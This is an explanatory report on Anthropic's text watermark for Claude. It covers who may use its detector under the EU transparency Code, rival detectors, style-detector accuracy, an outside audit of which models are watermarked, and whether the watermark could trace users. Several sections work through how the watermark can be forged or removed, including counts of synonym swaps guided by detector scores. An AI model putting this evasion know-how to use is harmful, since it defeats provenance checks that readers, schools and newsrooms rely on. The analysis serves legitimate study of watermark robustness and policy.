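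A freelance journalist might count as media, but Anthropic's page refers to organisations and doesn't mention freelancers. A freelance copywriter fits none of the listed groups. A client with access could run the check for a freelancer. Without such a client, a freelancer's best evidence is their own record of the work, such as dated drafts, a document's version history and saved chats with Claude.

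A small news publisher can apply as a media organisation, and Anthropic's page lists no minimum size. It is less clear whether a book publisher or a company that runs a blog would qualify.

Anthropic's free file checker reads only Content Credentials, and Anthropic states on the page that it "does not check text", so none of these people can use it in place of the detector.

### What the EU Code requires

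Article 50(2) doesn't specify who must be able to detect AI-generated content. In its July guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) states that the aim is to let people tell AI content from other content and verify where it came from. The duty is therefore meant to benefit everyone likely to come across the content, as well as authorities, researchers, journalists and other specialists.

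The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns this aim into specific commitments. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must follow, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. The basic rule is that if the public may see a system's output, the public must be able to use the detector. Signatories can provide it as a published specification, software or an online service.

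The detector must be free. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of checks if the service is expensive to run, but Anthropic is unlikely to qualify for that exception.

A second exception matters much more for Claude. It covers free-form text, such as a message or a passage that someone has copied out of a document. Signatories may restrict a watermark detector for such text to the extent that it is less reliable and could give misleading or low-confidence results. They must still admit experts with a legitimate need, including:

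- market surveillance authorities (which enforce the AI Act), other regulators and law enforcement;
- media organisations and fact-checkers;
- trusted flaggers, which are bodies that EU countries appoint to report illegal content to online platforms;
- independent researchers, educational and research organisations, and civil society organisations.

These groups get free access with no limit on the number of requests.

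Anthropic's list is close to the Code's. It omits trusted flaggers, but it begins with "such as", so Anthropic may accept them too. It also specifies "EU" civil society groups. The Code doesn't put "EU" before civil society groups, but it does concern access within the EU. A newspaper in Nairobi or Chicago can receive watermarked text from Claude, but the Code doesn't entitle it to a detector.

| Subject | What the Code requires | What Anthropic has published |
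|---|---|---|
| General public | Access, unless the exception for free-form text applies | No access to the text detector |
| Listed expert groups | Access, with checks and safeguards | Private preview |
| Price | Free | No price given |
| Number of checks | Unlimited for the listed groups | Nothing |
| How people use it | An interface suited to the people who need it | An API |
| Result | Clear, with the type of mark found where feasible | Nothing on a score or verdict |
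| Signed record | Available on request | Nothing |
| Submitted text | Deletion straight after the check | Nothing |
| End of the restriction | When more reliable methods become the state of the art | Wider access "over time" |
| Use alongside other companies' detectors | By 2 February 2027 | Nothing |

Anthropic's offer appears to fit the exception on who gets access, but the company's public statements are too brief to show whether the offer meets the other requirements. For instance, an API may not suit a small fact-checking group without a programmer unless Anthropic also gives approved users a web page where they can paste in text.

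Signatories to the Code must also measure their detectors' error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds. Market surveillance authorities can request documentation and access to the detector, but the Code doesn't clearly require companies to publish the error rates. Anthropic could therefore have given regulators figures that the public hasn't seen.

The duty to provide detection took effect on the same dates as the duty to mark output. The restriction on text detectors has no fixed end date. According to the European Commission's online guide to the Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should take place by June 2028.

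The exception also gives companies an incentive not to publish very low error rates. It lets a company restrict public access only while text detection is unreliable, so publishing such rates would weaken the company's case for doing so.

### How Google and OpenAI compare

The European Commission lists Google and OpenAI as having signed the same part of the Code, so they have made the same commitments on detection.

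Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 but offers outsiders no obvious way to check that text. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, Google's detection portal covers images, audio and video. Applicants must be active journalists (including freelancers) or verification professionals, and must have a work email address linked to a Google account. The form directs everyone else to the checking feature in the Gemini app. When the agency Opace looked on 30 October, Google's public checker did not accept text.

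Google DeepMind's public detector code is useful only to someone with the right key. Opace runs a free browser version with three demonstration keys. It lets visitors see how scores behave, but it can't find the watermark in text from Gemini or Claude.

Android Authority reported in August that OpenAI, like Google, uses SynthID on images. OpenAI also built a watermark for text but chose not to release it, and explained why in 2024. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it worried that people could easily remove the watermark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at OpenAI's scale, and that the burden would fall unevenly on non-native English speakers. Nemecek and colleagues still described the watermark as withheld in September 2026.

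OpenAI once offered the public a text detector that looked for signs of AI writing instead of a watermark. It withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Under these published terms, Anthropic's private preview gives outsiders more access to text detection than either rival does, though most people can't use the preview.

### Why the key must stay secret

Anthropic uses the same secret number, called the key, to add the watermark and to detect it. Publishing the key would be the simplest way to open detection to everyone. Anyone could then run a detector on their own computer without sending Anthropic anything, but they could also forge the watermark.

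With the toy detector, someone who had the key could fake or hide the watermark by changing a small number of words. The detector flags a 400-token text at 224 matches, and an average human text of that length has 200. The person could use the key to look up which synonyms would turn a 0 into a 1, and about two dozen well-chosen changes would make the text look like Claude's. An average text from Claude has 240 matches, so to hide the watermark, the person would need to remove only 17 by choosing synonyms that turn ones into zeros.

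A leak would also be hard to repair. Anthropic could give future models a new key, but billions of existing words would still carry the old watermark. The Code requires any replacement detector to recognise content that the company has already marked. If the detector kept checking for the old watermark, it would accept new forgeries made with the old key.

### What repeated checks can give away

An API keeps the key secret, but someone could still learn from its answers by changing a word, checking the text again and seeing whether the score fell.

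Suppose a writer starts with 400 tokens from Claude that have the average 240 matches. The writer replaces single words with synonyms, always at least five tokens apart. With a four-token context window, each replacement gives five tokens new random zeros and ones and removes half a match on average. The number of replacements needed to get below the threshold depends on what the detector reveals:

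| What the writer sees after each change | Changes tried | Changes left in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | About 20 | About 10 |
| Only yes or no | About 35 | About 35 |
| Nothing | About 65, for a 95% chance of escaping | About 65 |

If the detector shows an exact score, a writer trying to evade detection can undo every change that doesn't help, so the final text keeps nearly all of Claude's wording. If it shows only a yes or no, the writer can't tell which changes helped but knows when to stop. Without a detector, the writer has to change far more words to be reasonably safe.

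A forger can use scores in the same way. Starting with a human text with 200 matches, they would need about 40 tries to reach the threshold of 224, and would keep about 15 of the changes. A yes-or-no detector would give them almost no guidance until the text was close to the threshold.

These figures assume that a suitable synonym is always available and that the detector has one layer. They show why a company might hide the score from the public or limit how many checks each person can make. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage such limits, but the promise of unlimited requests for the listed expert groups takes priority. Those groups include schools, universities and newsrooms, which employ many people, so one careless or dishonest user at an approved organisation could cause some of the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

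Restricting the detector does much less to stop people who only want to hide Claude's involvement, because they can have another model rewrite the whole text without using the detector.

Restricting access to the detector also doesn't stop attackers who learn about the watermark by querying the AI model. United Nations University cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note in which such attacks removed or forged a watermark more than 80% of the time, for less than $50 in queries. These figures come from other watermarks and may not apply to Claude's. But a forger using this method would still benefit from a detector to confirm that the forgery had worked.

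Another reason for caution is that results can mislead people, and this is the only reason the Code gives for its exception. If anyone could run the detector, there would be many more false positives, often received by people who aren't trained to interpret them. An expert may interpret a positive result more carefully, but would still need the detector's error rates, which are unpublished.

### When the company that runs the test also judges disputes

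Nemecek and colleagues object that Anthropic would have too much control over the evidence. The company decides who may use the detector, sets its threshold and would handle disputes over its results. Anyone who believes a result is wrong can challenge it only with Anthropic's own tool.

Under the current rules, a university can test a student's essay and a newspaper can test a freelancer's article, but the student and the freelancer can't run the same test. They can't find out before submitting their work whether Claude's grammar corrections left a detectable watermark. They also can't test other writing they know is their own, which would be one way to show that the detector makes mistakes.

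Market surveillance authorities can examine Anthropic's documentation and test its detector. The Code also requires companies to correct substantiated failures in their systems when other people report them, but it sets out no procedure for overturning a single result.

Protecting the key doesn't explain everything Anthropic withholds. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the company could reveal the watermark's strength, and whether it switches the watermark off for predictable text, without revealing anything about the key. They add that disclosure wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because successful attacks such as paraphrasing don't use those details. Publishing the detector's error rates would likewise give an attacker little, and it would help people interpret a result.

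The argument for keeping the key secret is therefore strong, and the argument for limiting checks by anonymous users is reasonable, but neither justifies denying an accused person an independent way to test the result.

### Scores for accredited organisations

Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving accredited organisations access to a detector that returns scores. Researchers could then run the missing tests on edited Claude text and measure how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has corrected.

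This could work alongside a simpler public service that gives a yes, a no or "inconclusive" and allows a few checks per day. Accredited testers would see the exact score. The Code already encourages companies to consider different levels of access to detailed results, although its stated reason is to avoid confusing people.

An accredited laboratory could also retest disputed texts for people who don't have access to Anthropic's detector. Because the laboratory would still rely on that detector, it would need enough information to check the threshold and error rates independently. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish their rules for access, guarantee error rates at stated thresholds and provide a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the company alone. Anthropic could supply the scores itself, but no organization exists yet to accredit the testers.

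*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* proposes TTP-Detect, a method for an outside organisation to check for a watermark without the company's secret key. If such a method proved accurate enough, the organisation would not have to rely on the company's own detector.

### One place to check for several watermarks

Each company uses its own key, so a person who doesn't know which model wrote a text may have to try several detectors. IPTC, an international standards body for the news industry, describes the same problem with images, which fact-checkers must upload to each AI company's system in turn.

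The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and gives them several options:

- A common API could send each query to the right companies and return their answers in one format.
- A publicly readable signpost in the content could show which company's detector to use.
- A group of companies could run a shared detector that other signatories can join.
- Companies could agree on another method that works equally well.

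A signpost is easy to add to a file, since a Content Credential can already name the company. Plain text has no metadata, so the signpost would have to be in the wording. A pattern that anyone could read as "ask Anthropic" would itself be evidence that Claude was involved. Forgers might also be able to copy the pattern, and the Code requires safeguards against such misuse.

A common API avoids that problem because each company can keep its key and method private. Nemecek and colleagues recommend one that returns each company's score along with its error rates.

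Combining detectors also increases the risk of a false accusation. If five detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags an unmarked text is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.2%, and would then miss more marked texts.

A shared interface wouldn't automatically open detection to the public either, because each company could still use the exception for free-form text to restrict its part of the service to experts.

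### Watermarks that anyone can check

Some researchers have designed text watermarks with two keys. A company uses a private key to make the watermark, and anyone can use a matching public key to check it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that people can't use the public key to forge the watermark. Content Credentials use the same principle, which is why Anthropic's file checker can run in a browser without a secret key.

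One way to do this in text is to hide a digital signature in the choice of words:

1. The model writes an opening passage in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the passage and signs the hash with the private key. The signature is a string of a few hundred zeros and ones.
3. For each 0 or 1 in the signature, the model drafts the next few tokens repeatedly until their hash gives that number. This takes two drafts on average.
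4. A reader's software hashes the same groups of tokens to recover the signature, then uses the public key to check that it belongs to the opening passage.

Such a watermark would let the student and the university run the same test without sending the text to Anthropic or trusting the company to set a fair threshold. A valid signature would be much stronger evidence than a score just above a threshold, because it would be extremely unlikely to appear by chance.

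The main disadvantage of a signature is that it needs a long, nearly intact text. If a signature has 384 digits and each one takes four tokens, the signed part alone is about 1,500 tokens long. Changing one of those tokens has a 50% chance of changing a digit, and a single wrong digit makes the signature invalid. The software can add spare digits to correct some errors, but that makes the text even longer. The same edits weaken SynthID-Text gradually, and it can work on shorter passages.

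A public detector would also help people who want to remove the watermark, because they could check their text as often as they liked. A public-key design prevents forgery but not removal, so it suits long documents that people pass on unchanged better than emails or student essays.

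## Can anyone check for Claude's writing without Anthropic's key?

People without access to Anthropic's detector can't check a particular text for Claude's watermark. They can use software that detects AI-like writing, and researchers can test whether a Claude model uses a watermark at all. Some websites offer to find the watermark by searching for hidden characters, but Claude's watermark doesn't use them.

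### Websites that search for hidden characters

GPT Cleaner's *Claude Watermark Detector* is one example. It highlights invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, in text the user pastes in. According to the page, Claude inserts these characters to record where the text came from. The page was online by August 2025, a year before Anthropic announced a watermark, so its makers can't have designed it to find this one.

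Anyone can check Claude's text for hidden characters. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in 2025 people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI called a byproduct of training. They report that Claude's text contains none, which matches what Anthropic says. *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a script that found only ordinary characters in Claude's output. That check came before the first watermarked model, so it is only weak support for the claim that watermarked text has no hidden characters.

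A scanner may find hidden characters in a text, but they often come from a web page, a word processor or a chat window. Someone who pastes a quotation from a website into an essay can bring in unusual spaces without using AI. If the scanner finds nothing, the text could still carry the full watermark.

Some toolmakers acknowledge the limits of checking without Anthropic's key. *Claude Watermark Remover*, a tool on Product Hunt, lists hidden characters and leftover formatting, and its description says that nobody outside Anthropic can detect the statistical watermark. The maker of *Claude Watermark Detector*, also on Product Hunt, says that public text alone can't give certainty. That tool reviews visible features such as sentence length, repetition and punctuation.

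### Software that judges style

Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin sell more serious tools. Developers typically train this kind of software on large collections of human and AI writing, and it then estimates which a new text resembles. Anthropic says such software can pick up, for example, AI models' frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly".

Anthropic's detector checks only for matches with the key, regardless of how human or robotic the text sounds. A style detector should give Claude's text about the same score with or without the watermark, because the key doesn't consistently favour any word.

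The two methods also make mistakes for different reasons. Anthropic can largely calculate its false-positive rate using probability, regardless of who wrote the unmarked text. A style detector's error rate depends on how much AI writing differs from the human writing being tested, so its developers have to measure it, and measure it again when a new model writes differently.

### How accurate are style detectors now?

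Several recent studies tested current commercial detectors. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 unedited AI texts, including 65 by Claude Haiku 4.5. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of essays, news, fiction and academic writing. One co-author of the latter paper works at Pangram.

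Two other studies had AI models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, but none from Anthropic. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to either polish an existing abstract or write a new one from the article. It also tested abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

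| Study | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% of rewrites, depending on the model |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | About 3% of new abstracts, 20% to 36% of polished ones |
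| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 15% to 16% of new abstracts, 52% to 62% of polished ones |

The false-positive rates are low, but the smaller samples can't show how low. With no errors in 200 texts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. The larger tests make a rate well below 0.1% plausible for Pangram on the kinds of English text they covered.

These rates count only texts that the detector labels as AI. Pangram and GPTZero also have a "mixed" label, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positives became more common when it counted that label as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the study also accepted low-confidence results. A school that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating therefore can't rely on the low rates in the table.

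Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. The two detectors disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those Pangram reported AI writing and GPTZero didn't. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave Pangram an accuracy score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai detected more AI text but also flagged more human writing as AI.

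None of these studies tested Turnitin, which many universities use. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) lists it among tools whose advertised accuracy is "largely unverified". That paper's experiment used a detector from 2019, so its results are weak evidence about current software.

### Where style detectors fail

Style detectors can miss most of the text from a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of rewrites by Llama 4. After they added Llama 4 to its training, it caught only 3.8% of rewrites by the next model, Muse-Glimmer. The detectors failed most when a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models. Pangram also did worst on Muse-Glimmer, which accounts for the 79.8% in the table. Pangram retired the tested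 version on 30 September.

If Anthropic used the same key and settings for a new model, its existing key-based detector would still work on the new text, even if the model's style had changed completely.

Mathematics is difficult for both methods. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had recent models write passages for scientific papers, then extracted the text from the PDFs. Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary prose by the most advanced models but only 32% of the proofs. The researchers' own detector, which examines an image of the page, caught 92% of the proofs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the proofs evidently contained signs of AI writing that Pangram missed. An image-based detector wouldn't help with Claude's watermark, which is weak wherever the model has little choice of wording.

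Style detectors also have trouble separating AI editing from AI drafting. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the AI-polished abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers had asked for better prose and at least some changes, so this was heavier editing than a grammar check. When they ran all the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, each detector missed at least 96% of them. An author who openly uses AI to polish a paper may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who has AI write the paper and then disguises it.

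The table compares the two kinds of detector. The entries for Anthropic's detector follow from how the watermark works, not from tests.

| Text | Anthropic's detector | Style detector |
|---|---|---|
| Long, unedited prose from a watermarked Claude model | Best case | Usually works |
| Claude's text from before the watermark | No watermark to find | Usually works |
| Text from another company's model | No Claude watermark to find | Often works, but may miss a new model |
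| A person's draft, polished by Claude | Depends on how many words Claude chose | May flag it as AI or mixed |
| Claude's text after a humanizer | Probably weak or gone | Usually misses it |
| Mathematical proofs | Probably weak | Pangram 4 missed about two-thirds |

### Asking an AI model who wrote the text

Pangram's and GPTZero's labels indicate whether AI wrote a text, but not whether the AI was Claude. Desai and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models can often identify whether it was. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 unedited short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 AI models and asked which model had written each one. It named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

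This is the closest outsiders have to a test for Claude's writing, and it needs only an ordinary prompt. In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta used a similar method when it asked Claude whether AI had written a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Many people mocked the magazine for this. The story's author was later cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early, because models have since become as accurate as specialised detectors at recognising AI text.

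A model that identifies text as Claude's is still judging its style. When text came from the eight other companies' models in the test, Opus 5.5 named the right company at most 35% of the time. The models tested usually mistook text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. This may be because some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, which makes their styles similar. Anthropic's detector should not make this mistake, because Moonshot doesn't have Anthropic's key.

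### How to test a model for a watermark

Researchers can also look for a watermark without the key by asking a model the same kind of question thousands of times. Gloaguen and colleagues published such a test in 2025. Desyatirikov applied it to Claude in September 2026, repeated part of it in November and reported the results that month.

The test relies on the fact that the same key and context always favour the same next words. It asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four, for example peaches, plums, cherries and apricots. The sentence has two parts that the tester can vary:

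- the prefix, which is one of ten openings such as "I ate", "I chose" or "I picked";
- the context, which is one of nine digits, repeated several times.

Together they make a grid of 90 cells, and the tester collects several answers for each.

Any model may prefer plums, either in general or particularly after "I picked", but a watermark should make the preference depend on the digits. If the watermark's context window covers only the digits, the prefix doesn't affect the hash. A key that makes plums more likely after "3333" should therefore do so with all ten prefixes, while "7777" might make them less likely with all ten. The test's score is close to 10 when changing the digits shifts the preference in the same way for every prefix, and close to zero when it doesn't. A small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 10 with SynthID-Text and 1 without it.

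### Ten tests that found nothing

Desyatirikov first tried ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The versions varied the number of digits, replaced digits with nonsense words, used different fruit or had Claude write a paragraph first. None detected a watermark. In one version, Fable answered "pears" 612 times out of 628, which left almost no choice for a watermark to affect. In the other nine, the score never rose above 2.

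One possible reason is that Claude's software, like the variant described earlier, doesn't mark the word after a phrase copied from the prompt. With that variant, the open model's score fell to 1 even though the watermark was still active elsewhere.

The fix was to keep the digits out of the prompt, but the first two attempts produced false alarms. The first asked for "twelve copies of the digit 3", which made even the unwatermarked open model prefer certain fruit after certain digits. The second asked for two lines and compared the second choices. It worked on the open model but also gave a positive result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked. The request itself had changed the answers. Fable began with bananas 42% of the time when it had to repeat a number and 13% of the time when it had to use two different numbers.

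### The redesigned test

The final version showed Claude a forty-digit number with a space after each digit and asked it to write the number without spaces, followed by "plums", "limes", "dates" or "kiwis". The unspaced number therefore first appeared in Claude's answer. The nine contexts differed only in the last digit, so there was little reason to expect Claude to treat them differently.

Fable 5.1 chose kiwis 72% of the time when the number ended in 2, but only 19% when it ended in 5. To measure the last digit's effect, Desyatirikov adjusted for each prefix's usual share of kiwis, then subtracted the lowest digit's average from the highest. The difference was 0.57 for Fable, compared with 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic then listed as watermarked.

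Desyatirikov set the rules for a positive verdict before collecting the data. Fable passed the main statistical test but failed a condition that refusals not depend on the context. Anthropic's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number refused ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. The filter could have created the pattern by blocking some answers more than others. Under the rules, the verdict was therefore "inconclusive", although the pattern also appeared in the cells with few refusals.

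By November, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked, so Desyatirikov gave both models the same prompts again and also tested two newer models. The filter refused none of these requests. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that the last digits that made kiwis more or less likely for Fable 5.1 had the same effect for that model.

| Model | Month | Listed as watermarked | Shift | Correlation with Fable 5.1 |
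|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The correlations for the two September controls and for Haiku 4.5 in November mean little, because the shifts were so small.

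### What the audit supports

A large shift alone doesn't prove that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov ran the redesigned test on another open Qwen model, with different fruit, and found a shift of 0.59 without any watermark and 0.86 with SynthID-Text. Some models are evidently more likely to produce certain words after certain digits, so Fable's shift of 0.57 could have come from the same tendency.

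The change in Sonnet 5 is much better evidence. If the model just tended to pick kiwis after a 2, it should have done so in September too. The shift appeared only after Anthropic listed the model as watermarked, and it closely matched Fable's pattern. The refusal filter can't explain the shift, because there were no refusals. Models that share a key and split text into tokens in the same way should show similar patterns, which is also relevant to whether each user could have a separate key.

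Sonnet 5's result was still inconclusive under the rules for November, because the main statistical test narrowly missed the required level. Anthropic may also have changed something else about the model between the two tests. Sonnet 5.5 met the rule for detection, but that test was exploratory under the plan.

The result for Haiku 4.5 is the main one that doesn't fit. Desyatirikov used the default sampling settings, so the changed settings that Anthropic warns about for this model can't explain it. The model copied the long number correctly in only 46% of its November answers, which may have made the pattern harder to detect, but Desyatirikov leaves the cause open.

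The audit makes it likely that Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 use a watermark that depends on the preceding words, as Anthropic says. It doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 lacks one. On the open model, the original test almost always missed a single-layer watermark, even with 1,000 answers per cell, so even a very large test can miss a weak watermark.

### Why this can't test an essay

The seven tests in the table used about 30,500 answers in total, and the smallest used 2,304. A regulator or researcher could collect that many to check whether a company has switched on its watermark. But the method requires putting the model in the same situation repeatedly, so it doesn't work on a single essay, which records only one choice at each point.

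The results don't carry over to an essay either. Desyatirikov found that Fable picks kiwis more often after one particular number, but the hash gives unrelated results after "The weather today was cold and". A 400-token essay contains nearly 400 contexts, most of which occur only once. The smallest test used about 256 answers per context. At that rate, learning which words the key favours throughout the essay would take roughly 100,000 answers. The tester would also have to guess which Claude model might have written it.

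Researchers have found cheaper ways to learn which words some other watermarks favour, but Desyatirikov did not try to recover Claude's key or build a detector for its text. A student accused of using Claude could therefore cite the audit as evidence that Claude models probably carry a watermark, but it would not show whether the student's essay has one.

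## Does the watermark identify the user or the conversation?

Anthropic says the watermark identifies neither the user nor the conversation, and the published method behind it does not encode a name, an account number or a chat. But a company could build a traceable version that readers couldn't tell apart from the ordinary one, and nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check which kind Claude uses. Anthropic could also connect a text with a person more easily through the conversations and account details it stores.

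### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic said in its August post that the watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", and that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats with Claude.

Anthropic's promise that nobody can trace the watermark matters more than its promise that the key holds no information about the user. A key is a secret number, so it would contain nothing about a customer even if Anthropic gave each customer a different one. But if Anthropic kept a list of who had which key, it could trace the watermark to a customer. If both promises are accurate, customers don't have separate keys. Anthropic also writes "our key", in the singular, although it never states outright in the post that all customers share one.

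### Why the published method can't name anyone

The published version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark. Nemecek and colleagues explain that it carries no message and that its detector returns only a score for how well a text matches one key.

The zeros and ones behind that score depend on the key, the last few tokens, the possible next token and the layer number, but not on the user's account. If Claude writes the same paragraph for a hospital and for a student, both copies get the same score, so the score doesn't show which customer a copy came from.

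But Claude's watermark is "a version of" this method, and a company could change the method in at least two ways to make it traceable.

### Hiding an account number in the text

A multi-bit watermark carries a short message, such as a model version or an account number. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the message determines which key the software uses or which part of the vocabulary it favours.

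Twenty binary digits are enough to number a million accounts. In a simple design, the software would use the hash to assign each token to one of the twenty digits, then favour tokens whose value, 1 or 0, matched that digit. The detector would read each digit by majority vote among the tokens assigned to it.

If 60% of tokens are the favoured kind, as in the toy detector, the detector would read all twenty digits correctly in 95% of texts about 3,800 tokens long. Better designs need less text. Tests of WeaveMark, for instance, used 12-digit messages, enough to distinguish 4,096 accounts, in texts of 200 tokens.

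### Giving each customer a different key

The other way needs no message at all. A company could add the account number to the first hash:

- shared key: seed = hash(key, last four tokens)
- separate keys: seed = hash(key, account number, last four tokens)

The second formula in effect gives every account its own key. The text would read just as naturally. To trace a text, the company would run the detector once for each account and see which one produced a high score. With a one-layer watermark, a single computer could check a text of several hundred tokens against a million accounts in minutes.

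The company would need a longer text than for ordinary detection, because trying more keys gives more chances for a wrong one to score high by luck. The table shows this effect for the toy detector, with thresholds set to keep the chance that any wrong key passes at about 1%.

| Keys tried | Threshold | Tokens for an average marked text to reach it | Tokens to find the right key 95% of the time |
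|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 136 | 390 |
| 50 | 3.54 | 310 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 450 | 860 |
| 1 million | 5.61 | 790 | 1,300 |
| 1 billion | 6.71 | 1,120 | 1,730 |

An average text of about 790 tokens, or roughly 590 English words, would therefore be enough to identify one account among a million. A company willing to accept more mistakes could lower the threshold to 5.2, which the average text reaches at about 680 tokens, but there would then be about a 10% chance that at least one wrong key passed.

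The length of text needed grows slowly with the number of keys. A thousand times as many accounts adds only about 330 tokens to the average. An investigator who had already used other evidence to narrow a leak to 50 accounts would need only about 310 tokens.

Editing would interfere with tracing, as it does with ordinary detection. If the watermark used a four-token context window and an editor replaced a tenth of the tokens at random, the average text would need about 2,300 tokens to reach the threshold for a million keys. If the match rate were 55% instead of 60%, even the average unedited text would need about 3,150 tokens.

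But the company could also combine several texts it believed came from the same person. Ten anonymous blog posts of 400 tokens each would have an average combined score of 12.6 against the right key. After the same editing, the score would still be about 7.5. Someone who published regularly under a pseudonym would be much easier to trace than someone who wrote one short letter.

If each customer had a separate key, the watermark in a chatbot's text would identify the company that runs the chatbot. Identifying the person who typed the question would require that company's own records.

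### A practical reason to share one key

Giving each customer a separate key would make Anthropic's own detector worse. When a newspaper submits a text, Anthropic doesn't know which customer generated it, so the detector would have to try every key. With a million keys, the toy detector would need about 1,300 tokens to catch 95% of marked texts, compared with 390 for a single shared key. Anthropic has a legal duty to make Claude's text detectable, so it has good reason to avoid separate keys.

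The company could avoid the problem by using a shared key in most layers of the tournament and a customer's key in the rest. It would use the shared layers for ordinary detection and could use the others for tracing. The legal duty therefore makes separate keys less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### What tests of Claude reveal about its keys

Desyatirikov's tests, which had Claude choose a word after a long number, are the only published evidence about how Anthropic assigns its keys. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had similar preferences, which suggests that they share a key. If they do, the watermark wouldn't even show which of them wrote a text.

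The results are also evidence against the use of a new key for every request. Each new key would favour different words, so the preferences would cancel out over thousands of requests. A small pool of keys is still possible, because the preferences of only a few keys can fail to cancel out completely.

These conclusions hold only if the watermark caused the pattern, which is likely but not certain.

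The tests don't show whether customers have separate keys. Desyatirikov doesn't report how many accounts sent the requests and doesn't compare accounts. If all the requests came from one account, a key belonging to that account would have produced the same results as a key shared by everyone. The requests also went through the API, so they provide no direct evidence about the Claude app.

Two unrelated customers could extend the test by sending the same questions to the same model. When Desyatirikov split Fable's answers in half, the patterns in the two halves had a correlation of 0.99. Patterns from two accounts with the same key should match almost as closely, while clearly different patterns would suggest different keys. Each test on Sonnet 5 used 2,304 answers, so the cost would be modest.

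Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones. That seems too strong if a company gives every customer a different key in every layer, because comparing accounts should reveal this. But agreement between two accounts would be weak evidence about the rest. A company could reserve special keys for a few people it wanted to track, or use customer keys only in late layers, where they would have little effect on word choice.

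### What an audit would have to check

To answer this question fully, Nemecek and colleagues want an independent audit of how Anthropic manages its keys. An auditor would need to find out how many keys exist, whether customers share them, how Anthropic replaces them and who holds them. Other security-critical fields already audit key management, but no organisation is yet accredited to do so for AI watermarks.

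A list of keys wouldn't be enough, because the software could mix in an account number when it calculates the hash, as in the second formula above. The auditor would have to inspect the code that Anthropic actually runs and confirm that it receives no information about the user. Anthropic could change the code later, so the audit would need repeating.

Without an audit, neither users nor Anthropic can prove whether the watermark contains a hidden identifier, but it probably doesn't. No published evidence points to one, and Anthropic has specifically and publicly denied it. The published method supports that denial, and separate keys would weaken the detector that the company has to provide.

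### The conversations Anthropic stores

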